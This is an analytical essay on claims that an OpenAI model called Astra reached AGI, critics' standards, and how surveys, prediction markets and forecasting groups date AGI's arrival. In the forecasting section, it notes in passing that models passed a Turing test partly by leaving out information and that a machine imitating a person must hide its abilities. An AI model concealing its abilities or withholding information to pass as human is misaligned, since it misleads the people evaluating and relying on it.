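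On September 6, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived, credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of his company's chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Astra can't have persuaded Huang. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, quotes him as saying "I think we've achieved AGI" in March, when the best models could do almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. He was then accepting the podcaster Lex Fridman's billion-dollar-business standard. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he didn't mention this standard in September. No one had shown that Astra could meet it. Huang may still be right, but he sells the chips that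 Astra runs on, which is a good reason to want evidence.

### The people who disagreed

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do but declined to call it AGI, because the games are a small, closed world. The rules of each game never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and there is a definite way to win. A person starting a new job has none of these guarantees. The foundation says it made clear at the test's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI.

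Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, thought the test measured only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to something new. He was confident that researchers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

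Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same magazine that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. She concluded that Astra had not been shown to be AGI. Her argument supports withholding judgment better than it supports denying that Astra is AGI, since a critic without a definition is in the same position as Brockman.

Gary Marcus was more enthusiastic than his reputation suggests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols, so he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was making symbolic world models. He wanted to know how robust this ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also wondered how Astra would do on the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. As far as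 he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Three days later, according to Diario TI, he estimated that Astra might succeed at one or two.

### The ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the list on December 30, 2024. An AI would have to:

1. watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and summarize it accurately without spoilers;
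2. read a new mainstream novel and answer questions about it, including about things the text only implies;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without making anything up;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language;
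7. write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human help;
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays, also with little or no help;
9. make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, again largely alone;
10. turn mathematical proofs written in prose into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the ten tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two require an expert and four push the limits of the most capable people. Brundage wins their bet if AI can do eight by the end of 2027. Developers may adapt a system to a task within reason, using about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but they can't use a separate, unrelated system for each task. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if he does.

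ARC-AGI-3 is most relevant to the fourth task, but its turn-based games, played on a 64-by-64 grid, are much easier to handle than most commercial video games.

The bet is a poor way to show that Astra isn't AGI, because an AI that could do everything an ordinary adult or a competent expert can do would complete only six tasks and would still need two from the group at the limits of human ability. A reader objected in the comments that the books, screenplays and discoveries were closer to superintelligence. Roytburg presents the list as a description of what a well-educated adult can do, but most well-educated adults couldn't write an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

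Marcus and Brundage also agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but not that an AI with fewer successes must lack it. With a score of one or two, Astra hasn't provided that evidence, but it may still meet an easier definition.

### Who moved the goalposts

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a report by the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus and other independent critics of moving the goalposts, or demanding more after the original demand has been met. Forrester argues that Marcus helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, then shifted the debate to ten tasks, several of which look like superintelligence.

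The dates are against the accusation in its simple form:

| Critic | Reason for not calling Astra AGI | When the critic set it out |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Astra meets at most one or two of the ten tasks | The tasks date from December 2024 |
| Marcus | High benchmark scores don't show general intelligence | February 2026 |
| ARC Prize | Saturating ARC-AGI-3 isn't proof of AGI | At the test's launch in March 2026 |
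| Walsh | A child can do simple things that Astra can't | September 2026 |
| Johnson | No definition is stable enough | September 2026 |

ARC Prize and Marcus both stated their standards before the result. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made the February argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to an earlier claim that AGI was already here. Walsh gave his version after the launch, but he was applying the usual meaning of AGI, and he made a prediction that anyone with access to Astra and an eight-year-old can check. Johnson didn't propose a standard, so she could not have raised one.

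Forrester has a point about Marcus's choice of standard, because Marcus emphasized a harder one when an easier one was available. But Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus also judged Astra to fall short of conventional definitions. The fairest check would be to score Astra on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues used for GPT-5.

Forrester also published its own criteria in advance, in August 2025, and says Astra meets them. It defines AGI as software that can act autonomously in many areas by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building tools. But its first stage, "competent" AGI, works within one area and under close supervision, which hardly seems general or autonomous. Even so, Forrester finds that Astra barely meets two of the three criteria, and one of those depends on the programs Astra wrote in the PRO-LONG harness. Setting a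 standard early makes it harder to move later, but the standard can still be too low to mean much.

The people announcing AGI have changed their standards too. Huang dropped the requirement of a billion-dollar company. Brockman's standard had been almost any task on a computer, but he applied the term to a model that fails many such tasks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had complained in February that people were weakening the definition of AGI, often as the commercial incentives to do so grew.

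ARC Prize could face a stronger version of the accusation in future. For its next tests, it is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Most people can't design a better AI, so if the foundation uses tasks like that, it will abandon its rule that ordinary people must find the test easy. A machine could then fail the test without falling short of human ability.

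### What each side should make of it

People who expect a test to reveal AGI should accept that Astra can do what ARC-AGI-3 measures, at least when it can keep its reasoning. The games were a good example of something people could do and machines couldn't, but within six months that was mostly no longer true. The result still doesn't count as passing a test for AGI, because the foundation never presented ARC-AGI-3 as one. A closed model like Astra also couldn't win the foundation's $700,000 prize.

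Supporters of an economic test have less reason to be impressed. OpenAI left one of its benchmarks of economically valuable work out of the launch, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, which covers workplace tasks in 44 occupations, and did worse on tests of customer service and reasoning about long documents.

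Investors weren't convinced either. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better signal than share prices. When people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, and companies want to borrow more to invest, which should push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. Astra hardly moved real rates. Investors can miss things, but Goertzel's AGI Sputnik moment is supposed to make AGI evident to people outside the field, and bond traders who believed Huang would have had good reason to sell that week, which would have pushed rates up.

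Those who expect no single breakthrough agree with Brockman's "bits and pieces," but the evidence is more mixed. The best score on the Standard harness more than doubled between late July and early September, and ARC Prize saw a sudden change. But Live Science found that Astra scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm revised the index a few days later, and Astra then shared first place, according to its *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). How large an advance a model appears to be can depend on which tests are included.

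The result counts most against the view that LLMs would need a separately designed mechanism for world models or symbols, because Astra wrote its own symbolic notes. Marcus can still argue that he was right that such a system needs these things, even if his opponents say he was wrong about how it would get them. Neither side can be sure, because OpenAI hasn't explained how Astra works.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also supports both sides of the disagreement about memory. It shows how much a model's score drops when it can't keep its reasoning, but also that engineers could fix this within a game without a new theory of learning. But continual learning also requires the lessons to last. The human testers played about nine games in a session and could take what they learned from one into the next. Astra's notes last only until the end of a game, so its score doesn't measure whether playing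 54 games would make it better at the 55th.

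## How the disagreement changes forecasts of when AGI will arrive

In September 2026, OpenAI's president said he believed the company had reached AGI. A few months earlier, the median expert on a large forecasting panel had put its arrival at 2050. Forecasters can disagree this much for two reasons. They may mean different events by "AGI", and so could expect the same future yet give dates decades apart. Or they may agree on the event but disagree about how many discoveries it still requires. Most published dates depend on both the forecaster's definition of AGI and their view of what remains to be discovered.

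### Four milestones in 2009

In March 2009, Ben Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference for people working directly toward AGI. They asked when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third grader, do Nobel-quality science, and surpass human intelligence. For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

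*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that no participant expected superhuman AI to come before the other milestones, but that participants disagreed about the order in which AI would pass the Turing test, pass a third-grade exam and do Nobel-quality science. One expected Nobel-quality science before the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to imitate a person. Another thought better language processing might get a machine through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a child.

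Later results support both remarks. The models that passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test did so partly because their answers left out information they could have given. GPT-4 could pass school exams in 2023 but scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which any third grader can do.

The accuracy of the dates is harder to judge, because people can disagree about whether a forecast was right even when it names a milestone and a year. An LLM passed a five-minute Turing test about fifteen years before the median date, but the surveyors had told participants, if they asked, to think of a one-hour test.

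The participants also had to imagine AGI research receiving $100 billion a year (a typo made it $1 billion on some forms). Their forecasts moved by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers, and several thought so much money would slow the field down by turning scholars into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues note that the participants would have received the money themselves, so their doubts were probably sincere. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version, adds that participants were especially skeptical of concentrating money on a few approaches. Companies now spend several times $100 billion a year, and this does seem to have sped up progress toward passing the Turing test, but only after the transformer gave them an architecture to invest in.

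People who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic than most. At another conference, in 2006, organizers asked AI researchers, few of whom worked on AGI, when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% said "more than 50 years" and another 41% said "never."

### Every task or every occupation

The same group of people can give very different dates for what looks like one event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that science continued without disruption. Another was when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for the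 tasks and by 2116 for the occupations.

An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that full automation also requires economic deployment. (The review comes from RAND, which says that language models did the primary drafting and people directed and checked it.) But the question was about what machines could do, whether or not any employer used them. Perhaps people thought of translation and programming when asked about every task, but of midwives and judges when asked about every occupation.

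AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, and reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The date for tasks has come closer in each round:

| Year of survey | 50% date for every task | Years away |
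|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Only about 10% of the people invited to the latest survey responded, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts found its participants through published papers and those companies now publish less. The answers are also older than they look, because respondents gave them three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model and nearly two years before Astra.

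### Model cars, coders and top professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus tries to avoid vague questions by using resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question counts as having come true. It has two well-known questions about AGI, and in each of them a single system has to meet every condition:

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for Loebner's $25,000 prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
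| Exams | Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns and beat 75% of students in SAT mathematics | Average 90% on a test covering dozens of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
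| Forecast on July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Neither question requires the system to hold a job. A machine that forgot everything overnight might meet all the conditions, while one that could do any office job would fail the second question if no robot could assemble the model car. Sarma and colleagues argue that platforms have to choose narrow targets, which makes their dates earlier than those in surveys. That is probably right in general, but the model car requirement makes the date later, since most definitions of AGI don't require any physical skill. The forecast for Metaculus's AGI question moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so people have changed their minds a great deal even with the conditions written down.

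The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a much more demanding definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Falling short in just one, such as diplomacy, would mean AGI had not yet arrived. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (generalists with excellent records of prediction).

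Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving must therefore be later than 2050. The 80% is also a forecast that most panelists will agree AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as a forecast that AGI will exist.

The institute has failed to make that distinction before. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, one of the institute's reports had presented a forecast of other people's answers as a plain probability. In the corrected text, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that AI in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. An expert who was sure that rapid progress wouldn't happen could have given the same answer if she expected 23% of panelists to say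 wrongly that it had.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when a much narrower milestone will arrive. This is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such an AI could still be a poor teacher or lawyer, so a person could expect an automated coder in 2028 and the institute's kind of AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

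Kokotajlo gave several reasons for the change. One was that the length of the tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5 as he had previously estimated. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

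One person's forecast can also change with the definition. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median estimate for how much longer it will take before AI does half of those jobs is ten years. Adding the medians, which is only a rough method, gives about 2044. A newspaper could accurately report either date as when Alexander expects AI to transform office work, depending on whether "transform" means that AI is able to do the jobs or that it is doing them.

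### The wait for the next discovery

People who accept the same definition of AGI can still disagree about what today's systems lack. Some argue that LLMs can never become AGI, that a new paradigm will have to replace them, and that AGI is therefore too far away to worry about. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (May 2026) accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but disputes the third.

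He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that if something has gone on for a certain time, it will probably go on for about as long again. The mathematics is simple. Suppose the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, and today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait for the next one. If the next advance is less than *t* years away, the *a* years already gone make up more than a/(a + t) of the whole wait. Because every fraction is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 − a/(a + t), which simplifies to:

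chance of another advance within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

The transformer appeared in 2017, so in 2026 *a* is 9. The chance of an equally important advance within nine years is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%, and the chance within three years is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI requires such an advance should give it a 25% chance of appearing by about 2029.

The formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will last more than 27 years, until after 2053. Alexander can accept this because he only needs to show that an early date is too likely to ignore, and he seems right about that. But anyone who uses his calculation as a forecast should quote the chance of a late date along with the chance of an early one.

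The result depends heavily on which past advance counts as comparable. All of these are on Alexander's list of landmark discoveries, though he applies the formula only to the transformer and deep learning:

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
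| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multilayer neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander's choices fit the opponents he names. LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning without being an LLM, which suggests an advance about as big as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which suggests a bigger one. The formula is much less useful against Deutsch, who thinks nobody yet understands how people create explanations. If the field has never made an advance that big in its roughly 70 years, the formula gives about a one in eight chance of one in the next ten.

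The formula also uses only the time that has passed. Alexander argues that even if the easy discoveries come first, the time between advances tends to stay about the same, because fields usually attract more researchers as they grow. He thinks the formula overestimates the wait, since AI has gained researchers unusually fast and AI systems may soon help with the research.

He also expects companies to put a new paradigm to use quickly, because developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the data centers now exist. This is a good argument if the new paradigm runs on the same chips and learns from the same data. But a system that learned from its own experience, as Sutton wants, might need years of experience that isn't stored in any data center.

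Alexander also argues that companies will keep scaling LLMs as long as that works. If it stops working, they will spend a few months trying alternatives they already have, and progress will continue at the old rate. That could happen only if the right idea is already among those alternatives, which many skeptics doubt. This argument is also in tension with his first, because if a few months of searching would be enough, there is no reason to expect a nine-year wait.

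### When AGI needs more than one discovery

Alexander's formula gives a date for the next major discovery, but AGI might need two or three more. This changes the forecast for AGI more than it might seem.

Suppose, for illustration, that discoveries of the necessary kind arrive at random, one every nine years on average. The average number in ten years is 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.11, so the chance of none is e^(−1.11), or 32.9%. The chance of exactly one is 1.11 × 32.9%, or 36.6%, and the chance of exactly two is (1.11² ÷ 2) × 32.9%, or 20.3%. Subtracting these in turn from 100% gives a 67% chance of at least one discovery within ten years, a 31% chance of at least two, and a 10% chance of at least three.

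(For one discovery, the Lindy formula gave 53%. It is lower because the Lindy calculation allows for the possibility that discoveries are much rarer than one every nine years, while this calculation takes the rate as known.)

Two forecasters can agree on the rate of progress and still disagree about how much is left to do. One may think LLMs might need only ordinary engineering, which both expect to take less than ten years, while the other thinks several discoveries are probably missing.

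| Discoveries still missing | Chance of AGI within ten years | Optimist's weight | Skeptic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| One | 67% | 30% | 15% |
| Two | 31% | 15% | 30% |
| Three | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall chance** | | **75%** | **29%** |

Each overall chance comes from multiplying each weight by the chance beside it and adding the results. The skeptic's overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 17 years from now, in the early 2040s. The forecasters could argue about how fast science moves without learning why their dates differ so much.

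The calculation assumes that the whole field makes one useful discovery every nine years, however many are missing. If a separate group worked on each missing discovery and took nine years on average, the chance of having all of them within ten years would be 67% for one discovery, 45% (0.67²) for two, and 30% for three. Having more groups would therefore raise the skeptic's figure from 29% to 44%.

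Few surveys include a question about how many discoveries people think are missing, so the doubters in the AAAI survey could have had one missing idea or several in mind.

### How good past forecasts were

Experts' dates deserve less trust because experts have not been good at this before. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions, made from the 1950s onward, of when human-level AI would arrive, and found no sign that expertise helped. Among these, 34% of the 62 by experts and 39% of the 33 by non-experts put the arrival 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

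They weren't surprised, because people become good at predicting things when they get quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AGI may retire before the predicted date.

The evidence is limited because Armstrong had to convert vague statements such as "within thirty years" into single years, and because 15 failed predictions is a small number. A 2010 prediction that AI was 16 to 25 years away also still looks plausible, since it meant 2026 to 2035. AI Impacts' latest two surveys put machines that can do every task 24 and 18 years away, which fits the old pattern suspiciously well. But the earlier two surveys gave 45 and 37 years, which a habit of always saying "about twenty years" can't explain.

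Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, meaning hard work and money, from insight. People can predict grind fairly well. Insight is much harder to predict, because nobody can tell how close an unsolved problem is to its solution, and with AGI nobody even agrees on how to state the problem. So a forecaster who thinks AGI needs new insights should give a very wide range of dates. This applies to skeptics who are sure AGI won't arrive before 2060 as much as to enthusiasts.

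The disagreement also means that anyone who forecasts AGI from computing power has to justify the assumption that enough computing will produce it. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing to match biological reference points, such as the human brain, and her median date for AGI was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that the same kind of model gives about 2030 with newer data on algorithms and spending. Both dates depend on that assumption, because the model can only estimate when there will be enough computing.

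More recent forecasts about the next year or two are easier to check. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

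In another survey, people forecast AI's progress during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Their median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, so they were more optimistic than most groups, which may be why they forecast more accurately than Todd's group.

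Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected AGI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. A good record on benchmarks doesn't show who is right about AGI, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about whether a machine with those scores could run a hospital.

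### Whose forecast should change

Sarma and colleagues identify three questions that forecasts of AGI's arrival depend on. One is whether scaling present methods will be enough. People who think so tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it needs a few specific innovations say the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and those who think it needs a new paradigm say the 2050s or later. The other two questions are how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level and how fast it will change the economy.

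The optimist in the example should pay most attention to the next very large models. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If those models keep getting better at benchmarks but still fail at long, unfamiliar problems, the optimist should move some probability from "none" to "one". A 30-point shift lowers the chance of AGI within ten years from 75% to 65%. The change is small because, at one discovery every nine years, the missing discovery would probably be made within the ten years. This is Alexander's point, and it would make a failure of scaling weaker evidence for a distant date than many people assume.

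The skeptic's forecast should change most if an ordinary LLM shows one of the missing abilities. If an LLM learned a job over six months as well as a new employee does, the skeptic would remove continual learning from the list of missing discoveries. That would lower the number of missing discoveries by one in every row of the table and raise the skeptic's estimated chance of AGI within ten years from 29% to 55%.

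A shorter wait between discoveries would have about the same effect. If the average fell from nine years to four and a half, perhaps because an automated AI researcher did much of the work, the skeptic's figure would rise to 57% and the optimist's from 75% to 88%. News about automated research should therefore change skeptics' forecasts more than those of optimists, who already think there may be nothing left to discover. But it will do so only if skeptics believe that AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas and not just the writing of code.

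In November 2026, the testing group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is about 1.7).

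Kokotajlo and his coauthors then moved their forecasts much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Such a system is roughly one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. By November, he and his coauthors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

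The new dates depend partly on a questionable step. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a speedup of 1.7 or more by that November less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded all the futures in which the speedup didn't happen. This makes sense if METR's figure is correct, but that figure is a rough estimate that conflicts with the model's forecast. Either could be wrong, and a forecaster should give both possibilities some weight. The group acknowledges that it published quickly and may have made mistakes, though it doubts they would change the main conclusion. Several simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

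One of those methods uses engineers' own reports of how much faster they work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extends the trend in the extra speed AI gives them. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra is 0.5, and three doublings would bring it to 4 and make them 5 times as fast. The method's weakness is that these reports can be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

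Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complained that anyone who had believed Anthropic and OpenAI should have changed their forecasts months earlier. METR's report was still new evidence for people who had reasonably discounted the companies' claims, but it should have mattered less to anyone who had already accepted them.

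People who doubt that AI can handle messy, real-world work have less reason to change their AGI forecasts. Wiblin (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure it by having AI manage a real shop and café, with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If AI ran a café well, that would give these skeptics more reason to revise their forecasts than another perfect benchmark score would, though it would be weak evidence that AI can speed up research.

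Employment figures matter most to people forecasting when AI will affect the economy. A study of the Danish labor market found almost no effect from AI up to early 2024, and Sarma and colleagues note that this fits both a technology that will spread slowly and one that has only just started to spread. A large rise in unemployment among office workers would be strong evidence that AGI was near or already here, but without one, other forecasters have little reason to move their dates.

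Later that month, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Superintelligence is a different event again, so comparing the headline with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 makes the disagreement look bigger than it is. Lifland and colleagues' date for a superhuman AI researcher also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although they want companies to do so. If companies do slow down and 2027 ends without such a system, nobody will ever know whether the forecast would have been right without the slowdown.
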